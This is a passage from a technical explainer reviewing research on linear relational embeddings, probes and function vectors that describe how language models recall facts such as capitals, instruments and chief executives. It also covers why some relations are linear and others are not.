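| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
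|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

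The trumpet example that illustrates the method comes from a relation with middling results. The map for instruments matches the model's answer for 59% of musicians, although there are only six instruments to choose from.

The clearest failure is the relation between a company and its chief executive. The study's main text reports that GPT-J gave the right name for 69 companies (an appendix gives an average of about 90), but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness. Trying other layers and sets of examples did not help. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear process for this relation. They noted that the worst relations have people or companies as answers, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because the past-tense relation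 has 76 answers and its linear map almost always matches the model, while the relation between products and the companies that make them has 30 and its map matches only 31% of the time.

The same contrast appears in another model, OLMo-3-7B, released in 2025. Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, and the maps for mothers and chief executives also did very badly. They chose the layer and β on the same subjects that they scored, which tends to raise the results and so makes the low scores more convincing.

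Some of the high scores deserve less confidence. The capitals test used only 16 countries once the eight examples were set aside. Both studies also compare only the first token of each answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo-3 which university a person had attended, it began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map gets credit for predicting that word without identifying any particular university. For a similar reason, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* prefers causality to faithfulness, which can be high simply because a model often gives the same answer. First-token scoring should also have made it easier to predict a person's father, since the 968 fathers in the dataset share only 400 first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, but the map still failed.

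Faithfulness and causality were correlated across relations (0.84), which supports the view that the good maps describe something the model uses. But the correlation depends on the researchers' settings. They chose β to make the two scores agree as closely as possible, and they chose the layer and the number of directions to maximize causality. With β = 1, the correlation would have been 0.58. When they chose the layer and the number of directions to maximize faithfulness instead, it was 0.74.

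Causality was also higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. Even for chief executives, 31% of the edits worked. One likely reason is that an edit only has to move the state close enough to another subject's for the model's remaining layers to produce the new answer, whereas a prediction requires the map to replace those layers.

### Where in the network the maps work

Faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of layer. For the sports that athletes play, it was high from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then collapsed. The model still has the fact after that point, since it goes on to name the right sport. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the state at the end of a name both carries information about the person and has to predict the next token, which in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" is "plays". In the late layers, information about the next token may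 replace information about the person.

They tested this by removing the words between the subject and the answer, so that examples took the form "Roger Federer tennis". The next token after "Lionel Messi" was then the sport, and faithfulness kept improving in the late layers. So the late collapse is probably due to the words that come next in the prompt, and a researcher who looked only at the last layers would wrongly conclude that the relation isn't linear.

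Edits stop working at an earlier layer than predictions do. By the middle of the network, attention heads at later tokens have already copied information from the unedited state of "Davis", so changing that state afterwards can't undo this. Replacing Davis's state with Cat Stevens's fails at about the same layers, so a failed edit in a late layer is poor evidence against a linear map.

### Why an offset is not enough

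Hernandez and colleagues calculated their fixed offset as the average of o − s over the same eight examples. The offset did worse than the affine map partly because a matrix can merge the states of subjects that share an answer. A matrix can also move information from one direction to another, which may be necessary because the middle layers can store "trumpet" along a different direction from the one the last layer reads.

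For example, suppose a musician's state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for trumpeters and −1 for tuba players, and the second is 1 for people born in America and −1 for everyone else. Suppose also that the output is "trumpet" if the second coordinate of o is positive and "tuba" if it is negative. A trumpeter born in France has the state (1, −1), and a tuba player born in America has the state (−1, 1). Adding an offset v changes both second coordinates by the same amount, so the tuba player's stays larger than the trumpeter's and no offset can give both the right answer. A matrix that copies the first coordinate into the second and drops the birthplace gives the right answer for everyone.

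An offset can work if the state already stores the answer along the answer's output direction. The offset then only has to raise the scores of all instruments above those of cities, languages and other kinds of words. The constant b in an affine map does roughly this, and how much it matters depends on the relation.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, measured this by removing the constant b. They built maps in GPT-J for the relations in BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set of Gladkova and colleagues. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as a noun and its plural, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness, compared with 95% for the full map. On the other relations, removing b lowered faithfulness from 61% to 40%. Adding a vector without a matrix couldn't reproduce the word forms.

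A test of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in several languages shows the difference more clearly. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19%, the constant alone 45% and the full map 70%. This is probably because "cats" is already close to "cat", so the subject's state indicates what kind of answer to give, while nothing about a banana requires the next word to be a colour. Xia and Kalita did not test edits, so their results show that the maps imitate the model, but not that the model itself computes answers this way.

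The maps also depend on enrichment. Faithfulness was much lower when Hernandez and colleagues applied the method to the subject's embedding, before the first layer. This is evidence that the maps don't rely mostly on the spelling of names.

### Trained probes find more

An LRE can fail because the relation isn't linear in the model's states, or because it is linear in a way that eight Jacobians don't reveal. Hernandez and colleagues also tried fitting the matrix by regression on pairs of subject and object states from the same eight examples. As expected, this did worse than their method, because eight subjects differ along at most seven directions, and regression on them gives no information about the thousands of others. A Jacobian, even from a single subject, records how the model responds to changes in every direction.

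With more data, regression has an advantage because it uses the actual differences between subjects. The Jacobian gives only the slope at each subject, which can be a poor guide to those differences, as the S-shaped curve showed. Multiplying the whole matrix by β corrects the average slope, but it can't correct one direction by more than another.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, fitted affine maps to 75% of the pairs in each relation, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, because they still had fewer pairs than dimensions. On the remaining pairs, they measured how much the map increased the cosine similarity between the subject's vector and the object's vector. The 28 relations ranked in much the same order by this measure as by faithfulness, with correlations of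 0.86 to 0.90. The differences between relations remained even with more data.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same relation. Chief executives had a moderate gain of 0.62, compared with 0.92 for constellations, but a map could achieve a large gain by sending every company to the centre of the region for people's names, without identifying anyone. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a better direction does not have to produce the right top token.

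Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, directly compared a trained probe with LREs. Their relations link a sentence to its language, its tense, whether it is subjective, and whether it is true. For each property, they asked the model a question about the sentence and recorded the probability it gave each possible answer. They then trained a linear probe to reproduce these probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence without the question. They minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and trained on 80% of the 8,000 to 10,000 sentences for each property.

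In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the probe matched the model's answers about tense with an F1 score of 0.95 (1 is perfect), while the LRE scored only 0.48. So the Jacobian method can miss a relation that is almost perfectly linear. For truth, the LRE did slightly better than the probe, at 0.92 against 0.90. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the two methods needed different prompts. Also, in four of the eight combinations of model and property, the best value of β was the largest one that Valer and colleagues tried, so a wider search might have improved the LRE's results. Their probe was also faster, taking about 40 minutes for all layers of a relation, while the LRE took 30 minutes for a single layer.

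This method needed less compute, so they could test every layer. Probes could read language and tense from the early layers, but read subjectivity and truth best from the middle ones. Rewording the question usually made little difference in Llama-3.1-8B, though asking in Italian which language a sentence was in lowered agreement by about 7 points. Gemma was more sensitive to wording. Asking in Italian or Spanish lowered agreement by 12.5 points on average, and the choice between labels such as "True/False" and "Yes/No" affected its early layers most. How linear a relation appears therefore depends partly on how the researcher phrases it.

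None of these properties has more than 20 possible answers, so the results are weak evidence about relations such as that between a company and its chief executive. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* comes closer to testing such relations, with 42 about people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. The researchers trained one affine probe per relation on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. They trained each probe to match the direction of the output vector for the answer's first token, ignoring the vector's length. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank over the whole vocabulary, which averages 1 for an answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

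Averaged over five language models at their best layers, the scores were 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. The paper presents this as a reversal of Hernandez and colleagues, who, it says, had reported a lack of linear encoding for output vectors. That overstates the conflict. The earlier study aimed at the model's last hidden state and did not claim to have ruled out a map to the output vectors. The main differences between the studies are in what they fitted and how they scored it:

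| Study | Data for each map | Target | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Jacobians at 8 subjects | Model's last hidden state | Top token matches the model's |
| Lu and colleagues | 75% of pairs | Object's vector | Gain in cosine |
| Valer and colleagues | 80% of sentences | Model's probabilities for 2 to 20 answers | Top answer matches the model's |
| *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* | 80% of subjects | Output vector of the correct answer | Rank of the correct answer |

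The scores in the last row are not directly comparable with faithfulness because a correct answer ranked second counts as 0.5 in the average but as a failure under faithfulness. A stricter check used facts from Wikipedia that the models had demonstrably learned. The probes ranked the right answer first for 53% to 55% of these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. For the languages a person speaks, the figure was around 85%.

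A trained probe can also succeed by using clues that the model ignores, whereas a Jacobian is derived from the model's own computation. Many of the attributes tested for people, such as sex, country of birth and main language, are fairly easy to guess from a name. Even on the input embeddings, before any enrichment, the probes scored 0.44 for people. The rise to 0.69 in later layers suggests that the model adds a good deal of information in linear form, but without interventions the study can't show that the model reads it out linearly.

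The researchers also did not train probes for the hardest cases. Their relations for companies included the main founder but not the chief executive. For people, their data collection instructions asked for the names of fathers, mothers and spouses, but none of these was among the seven relations they tested.

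## Do these maps capture the relation or only a property of the subject?

An affine map that takes Lyon to "France" and Osaka to "Japan" might represent the relation "is a city in", or it might only extract the country associated with the subject. In the second case, it should also take the Eiffel Tower to "France" and sushi to "Japan", although neither is a city. A high score on cities is compatible with both possibilities, so the obvious test is to try the map on other subjects.

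### Swapping maps between relations

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every relation and put the scores in a table. The entry in row i and column j is the share of relation j's subjects for which map i gives the right object, so the diagonal contains each map's score on its own relation. They counted an answer as right if its first token matched the true object, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had compared the map with the model's own answer.

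On the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, most maps did best on their own relation and poorly on the others, though several of those other scores exceeded 0.7. Some overlaps make sense. For example, the maps for the gender people associate with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait can partly replace one another. Other overlaps come from the scoring. The map for the first letter of a word also works for superlatives, probably because "smallest" starts with the same token as "small".

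Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations with deliberate overlaps, and the table split into blocks. In the gender block, each of the three maps scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation map beat the character-trait map on character traits. Another block contained relations whose answers are countries, and a third contained opposites of adjectives, nouns and other words. In a fourth block, the answer is already part of the subject's name, as with theorems named after mathematicians, so a map only has to copy it. Maps scored zero on relations from other blocks when the relations had no property in common. The same blocks appeared in two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The relations about age did not form a block, even though their meanings are related.

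Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", and do not encode specific relations. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a relation. "Gender associated with X" is arguably one relation that the dataset splits by type of subject. Opposites fit the conclusion less well, because "cold" isn't a property of "hot" in the way that France is a property of Lyon. Cross-evaluation also mostly changes the subjects, so it shows that a map can work across types of subject. To show that a map doesn't depend on the relation, researchers would need to test it on two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer.

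### One small tensor for 47 maps

If the maps share properties, storing a full matrix for each is wasteful. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so one matrix has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, and 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single tensor network, a set of small arrays that together produce a matrix for any relation. In its simplest form, the matrix is

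W = B(r₁M₁ + r₂M₂ + … + rₖMₖ)A.

A reduces the subject's state to a short list of numbers, the M's are small matrices, and B expands the result back to full size. All relations share A, B and the M's. Only the weights r₁ to rₖ differ between relations, and the network calculates them from a vector for the relation. For example, with lists of 100 numbers and eight small matrices, the total is 4,096 × (100 + 100 + 8) + 8 × 100 × 100, or about 932,000 parameters.

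Networks with under a million parameters scored higher than both the 47 Jacobian-based maps, which averaged 0.41, and separate limited-rank maps for each relation. This may be because, with a million parameters in total, 47 separate maps could each respond to only two directions in the subject's state, while a shared network can use a hundred.

The word "compression" is slightly misleading here, because Christ and colleagues trained the network from scratch to predict the true objects instead of shrinking the existing matrices. The comparison with 0.41 also seems to include facts the network was trained on. On unseen facts from the 79 relations, it averaged 0.42, against 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer. It beat that guess on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on 22. The saving also isn't direct evidence for the property account, because it appeared on the original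 47 relations too, where few maps can replace each other.

A harder test is to give the network the vector for a relation that was not in its training data. Except in arithmetic, it produced good maps only for relations so close to a training relation that the two maps were interchangeable. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", the network produced maps for unseen additions and subtractions that scored 0.96 on average. A property of the number 13 can't explain this, because the same 13 has to lead to 19 for "plus 6" and 10 for "minus 3". So a linear map can depend systematically on the relation, at least in a domain as regular as arithmetic.

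### Predicting linearity without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues approached the question from the subject's side by adapting the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like an LRE, it averages Jacobians, but over a thousand varied prompts and all later positions in each, producing one matrix J per layer. Multiplying a hidden state by J and applying the model's unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for instance, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens only covers concepts that fit in a single token, although the researchers also describe extensions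 to longer phrases.

The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues uses a single neutral prompt, "{} is known for", and takes the Jacobians at several subjects of the same type, such as other countries. If s is the state of the subject and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of these reference subjects, the main version is

mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)].

The subtraction removes what the subject shares with the reference subjects. For Russia, the aim is to find "vodka" and "Kremlin" rather than "Europe". But the subtraction can also remove the answer if the reference subjects share it. When all eight reference subjects were French, the median rank of "French" for other French people worsened from 47 to 665. A second version therefore omits the subtraction and uses only Jᵢs.

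To score a relation, the researchers asked the model a question, such as what a country's capital is, and looked up how highly the lens ranked the model's answer. The relation therefore affects the score only by determining which token they look up. The median rank was about 7th for capitals and about 32,000th for chief executives. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LREs, which rose to 0.78 after adjusting for the number of subjects per answer and how common the answer tokens are.

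Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to salience. On this view, a relation looks linear if the subject's state already evokes the answer, regardless of the question. In a separate check, they let the model write freely about each subject. The right country appeared for 96% of cities, but the right father appeared for only 11% of people. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the right object was among the lens's top five tokens.

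The correlation is weaker in other models, ranging from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B across six of them. In Qwen3 8B, it was only 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 after the researchers added a line break at the start. In the same model, a simpler method that applies the unembedding directly to the subject's state reached 0.79. The lens is also much worse at predicting which individual facts a map gets right, with a median correlation of 0.24 within a relation. These results are correlational, so they don't show that the LREs use the information the lens detects.

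### Too few answers, too many answers

The prediction fails for relations with very few possible answers and for those with very many. For the gender of a name, faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than the lens predicted. No name is "known for" its gender, but a map that only has to choose between two answers can succeed even if neither is salient. The result for the continent of a landmark was similar. For fathers, mothers and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer, faithfulness was 38, 30 and 26 points lower than predicted.

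But the gender result depends on requiring the lens to rank the model's exact word highly. When Rohweder and colleagues accepted any word of the right gender, the median rank was about 11th, better than for all but three relations, but the map still matched the model for only 53% of names.

Some of the data are also poor evidence about relations of any kind. Predicting only "University" can count as a success, for instance, because 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset start with that word. Similarly, 61% of the mothers' names and 58% of the fathers' names share a first token with another name in the same relation. The years in which American presidents were born and elected at first gave perfect faithfulness because OLMo-3 splits off the space before a number as a separate token, so the map and the model matched by predicting only that space. With the space moved into the prompt, the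 scores were 0.74 and 0.79. Leaving this error in would have lowered the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

The model associates other subjects' names with something other than the subject. For Rolf Thommessen, an actor, the top token in the lens was the start of "whistleblower", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing services. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also stands for computer-controlled machine tools. A map may fail on such a subject because its input represents the wrong thing, even if the map itself is good.

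### Separating the relation from salience

If salience alone determined the answer, the model's hidden state for Turkey would yield the same city whether the question was about its capital or its largest city. One test is therefore to change only the relation, keeping the subject and the kind of answer fixed, and check whether the answer changes to match. Another is to take the information about the relation from a prompt about one subject and apply it to a second subject. If that information encodes the relation, it should produce the second subject's answer rather than the first's.

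Rohweder and colleagues ran the first test on LREs. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, took the LREs for "capital" and "largest city", and combined the constant b from one with the subject term βWs from the other. They did the same for the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were right for the relation that supplied the constant.

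| Relation of the constant | Subjects | With its own subject term | With the other relation's subject term | With the entity lens | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The relation therefore seems to be mostly in the constant. For example, suppose the subject term for Turkey adds 3 to the score of Ankara, 3.5 to Istanbul and nothing to foreign cities. The constant for capitals adds 2 to every capital and 1 to every other big city. Ankara then beats Istanbul by 5 to 4.5, even though the constant adds the same amount to Ankara as to Canberra. If the constant for largest cities instead adds 1 to Ankara and 2 to Istanbul, Istanbul wins by 5.5 to 4.

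This is the best evidence so far about what the parts of an LRE do, but it comes from two pairs of relations and a few dozen subjects. The LREs themselves got only 12 of the 22 countries right, and the researchers had chosen β on some of the same subjects. The drop from 12 to 8 for largest cities also suggests that the subject term contains some information about the relation. The father and mother relations would have been a stricter test, because the answers to both are people's names, but the maps for those relations are almost never right.

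### Vectors that select a task

An LRE is a researcher's approximation of the model, so its constant term may not correspond to anything the model uses. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the relation in the model's own activations, using prompts that demonstrate a task by example. One such prompt is "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", which a model should continue with "bad".

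They recorded the average output of each attention head at the last token of many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, they took the ten heads with the largest effects, out of 448, and added up their average outputs for a task to get that task's function vector.

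They then added this vector to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an opposite 55% of the time, up from 1.5%.

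Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a non-linear computation in the layers after the one where it is added. It isn't an offset from subject to object, because one function vector can produce opposites in both directions, which no offset can do. It also has almost no effect in the late layers, where an offset pointing to the answer should still work. A vector can therefore represent the relation even if the step from subject to object is not linear.

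A simpler explanation, that the vector just promotes a type of word, accounts for a good part of its effect for capitals but very little for opposites. When decoded with the unembedding, the vector for capitals does give "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test how much this matters, the researchers built substitute vectors that promote the same 100 top words to the same degree. The substitute reached 58% for capitals, compared with 83% for the real vector, but only 5% for opposites, compared with 48%. This difference makes sense because knowing that the answer is an adjective doesn't help much in finding the opposite of "salty".

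Adding and subtracting function vectors sometimes produces a vector for another task, as with word vectors in analogies. For example, subtracting "copy the first item" from "capital of the first country in a list" and adding "copy the last item" gave a vector for "capital of the last country". This vector produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-J given ten examples. The same method failed for translation into French, where it scored 6% against GPT-J's 45%.

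### One relation, several vectors

If a function vector represented only the relation, it shouldn't depend on the prompt's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors for seven relations in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The researchers then selected attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in any format, and called the sum of those outputs a concept vector. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors had at most four in common.

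Opiełka and colleagues tried both kinds of vector on a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". A function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French opposites, and one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket, the first character of an answer such as "(d)". Concept vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever prompts they came from, but did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the task. They suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. So these models have a more abstract code for the relation, but they apparently don't mainly rely on it to answer.

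*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors also tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. In the same study, attempts to get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 models without examples failed, possibly because of how those models scale their activations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds function vectors another way, by looking for attention heads whose output on a task departs from its predicted average, so they don't seem to be a by-product of one search method.

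### How the relation meets the subject

Agarwal (2026) ran the second test in *Relation Before Entity*, moving the relation from one subject to another. He copied the hidden state at the last token of a prompt such as "the language of Japan" into the same place in another, such as "the capital of France". The model would then output "French" if the copied state contained only the relation, or "Japanese" if it contained only Japan's answer. In the best middle layer of each of four models, the relation transferred without the old answer 79% to 86% of the time, and the old answer transferred at most 11% of the time. In late layers, the old answer transferred more often than the relation alone.

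By Agarwal's measure, the relation starts to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject does. Information about the subject exists earlier, but at the subject's token. In early layers, replacing the state at that token changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time. Salience at the subject can't explain why the answer changes from "Paris" to "French", since the subject is still France. The example allows a weaker reading, in which the copied state specifies only that the answer should be a language. Ruling that out would require pairs of relations with the same type of answer, such as capital and largest city.

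Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found a similar division. They trained linear probes on the output of the attention heads just before the model names the object, and the probes identified which of five relations the text expressed with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 65% when they kept only the part of each head's output that came from the subject's last token. With 16 relations, F1 scores in Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.99 for "constellation" to 0.40 for "part of". Relations with more possible objects tended to be harder to identify. The probes show that the information is present, but they don't show that the model uses it.

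A small theoretical model shows how the pieces could fit together. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, a one-layer transformer learns random facts, and each subject's vector becomes roughly a sum of vectors for all its attributes. The multilayer perceptron then picks out the attribute that the prompt asks for. Its units output zero for negative inputs, which is enough to build a switch. Let x be a number between 0 and M that belongs to one attribute, and let g be 1 if the prompt asks for that attribute and 0 if not. A unit that computes

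max(0, x − M(1 − g))

outputs x when g = 1 and 0 when g = 0. When the researchers froze the perceptron and gave it suitable vectors for entirely new facts, it still selected the right attributes, so it had learned to select and had not memorised the facts.

For any one relation, g is fixed and the output is linear in x, so a separate matrix for each relation can describe the selection exactly. The whole mechanism is non-linear because x and g interact. This would explain how LREs can work well for single relations without containing the rule that chooses between them. It is uncertain whether large models work this way, but there is some evidence about where they make the choice. For facts learned in fine-tuning, *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) traces one route of recall to relation-specific processing in the last perceptron layers, at the token just before the answer.

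## Why are some relations linear and others not?

Relations that linear maps fail to capture tend to involve facts that people seldom write down. Many texts mention France together with Paris, but far fewer mention a particular company together with its chief executive. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tests whether this matters by counting how often each subject appears with its object in the pretraining data, the general text used in the first phase of training.

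### Counting facts in the training data

The researchers studied 24 of Hernandez and colleagues' factual relations in three models with public training data: GPT-J and the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. OLMo's developers also publish the order of the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researchers could therefore rebuild the training batches and count how often a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence of tokens. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names took 900 processors about a day. They could not rebuild the batches for GPT-J, so they counted how often the pairs appeared in the same document.

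They then built LREs for OLMo at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training, and measured their causality scores. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. Its correlation with how often the subjects appeared was only 0.66, and with the objects 0.59, so it seems to matter that the two appear together, not only that each appears often.

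The maps became very good, with average causality above 0.9, once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred a mean of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations that had passed the threshold by an early checkpoint usually had good maps already, so exposure seems to matter more than training progress. The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

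Some relations break the pattern. Given five examples, OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score is only 44%. A star and its constellation appear together about 21 times on average in the entire dataset. The relation between products and companies, which is also rare, shows a similar gap. The model can evidently recall these facts without a good linear map, and the researchers leave open how it does so. The reverse also happens. At one point during training, the map from foods to their countries of origin had a causality score of 65%, while the model's accuracy was 42%.

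For eight commonsense relations, the correlation with frequency was only 0.42. Co-occurrence is a worse measure of exposure here because a model could learn what a historian does, for example, from texts that don't contain both "historian" and "researching history".

None of this shows that frequency causes linearity. A proper test would require training the same model several times and changing only how often certain facts appear, which the researchers considered too expensive. In their data, common relations also differ from rare ones in other ways. Many of the common relations are about countries and have a limited set of well-known answers, while relations such as a person's father or a company's chief executive are rare and have a different answer for nearly every subject. Frequent pairing probably also makes an answer more salient, as measured by the entity lens. A low score at an early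 checkpoint may only mean that the model has not learned the facts yet.

The pattern is also much weaker for individual facts. The researchers trained a regression to estimate word counts in the training data from how well the LREs worked. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, much more often than those of a regression based only on the model's confidence and accuracy. But its estimates of how often a particular subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. The estimate for a single object could also vary widely depending on the subject. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the facts about Prince William and 131 from those about Prince Harry.

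### What training pushes towards

These counts may indicate when linear maps appear, but they don't explain why learning to predict words should produce them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive linear structure from the training objective in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. Like the co-occurrence theory of analogies, their model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

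They give two reasons to expect linear structure. One concerns the log-odds of "queen" against "king", which are h · (u(queen) − u(king)) for a last hidden state h. Suppose the odds of female against male are the same for every pair of words and in every context that leaves sex open. Then, for all these contexts,

h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = h · (u(woman) − u(man)).

The difference between the two steps is therefore perpendicular to every such h, so the steps are indistinguishable in these contexts. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text they often are not. For example, there have been more kings than queens, so a context about rulers shifts the odds towards male words.

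The other reason comes from gradient descent, the method that trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error. After a context that settles that the person is female, "king" should have almost no probability compared with "queen". The exponential in the model's formula never reaches zero, so training can always reduce the error a little more by moving the two words further apart. Let v = u(queen) − u(king), and let h₁ and h₀ be the hidden states after a female and a male context. The relevant part of the error is

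exp(−h₁ · v) + exp(h₀ · v),

and each training step moves v along a mixture of h₁ and −h₀. The same two states also act on u(woman) − u(man), so both steps grow in the same direction.

For example, let h₁ = (1, 0) and h₀ = (−1, 0). Training then increases only the first coordinate of each step. If the two steps start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), they point in opposite directions. Once the first coordinates reach 10, the steps are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their initial differences remain but hardly affect their direction, so the cosine between them is 0.98. Jiang and colleagues prove that the directions become identical in the limit. If the hidden states are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length, the difference h₁ − h₀ also lines up with v.

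In simulations with three to seven concepts, the steps for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97 with each other. The evidence from LLaMA-2 was weaker. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with the differences between related word pairs than with those for other concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

The theorem about gradient descent covers a simplified part of training, and the model assumes that a word's identity reveals all of its concepts. More importantly, the theory predicts linear structure for every yes-or-no concept it covers, so it doesn't explain why the relations for capitals and chief executives should differ in how linear they are. Gradient descent would make fewer of these updates for a rarely mentioned contrast, which might connect the theory to frequency, but the simulations don't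 test this.

### Would another model have the same pattern?

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. Otherwise, a linear relation might be an accident of one training run, because two models can make identical predictions with different hidden states, as the example of changing coordinates in the first section showed.

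To see why, let f(s) be the last hidden state after a text s, and f(s, q) the state after the same text followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" The relation is linear if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text,

f(s, q) = A f(s) + a.

Now take a second model with the same probabilities and the same number of dimensions, and call its states k. If the first model's hidden states span the whole space and the differences between its unembedding vectors do too, an older theorem guarantees an invertible matrix M with f = Mk for every text. Substituting this into the equation and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

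k(s, q) = (M⁻¹AM) k(s) + M⁻¹a,

so the relation is linear in the second model as well.

The argument can fail if the model does not use all of its dimensions for prediction. Suppose hidden states have three coordinates, but the unembedding vectors are all zero in the third. The third coordinate then cannot affect the predictions, so one model might store the language of the text there linearly, while another stores a scrambled version. Marconato and colleagues therefore require the linear property to depend only on directions that affect the next-token probabilities. With this restriction, the result also covers models with different numbers of dimensions.

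If the conditions hold, whether a relation is linear depends on what a model predicts, not on its architecture. But the theorem doesn't determine which relations are linear in all the models and which in none. It also requires the models to share a vocabulary and assign exactly equal probabilities, and two separately trained models are unlikely to assign equal probabilities. Sufficient training would lead them to the same probabilities only if both could reproduce the distribution of real text exactly. They can't, because the formula gives a nonzero probability even to sequences that never occur.

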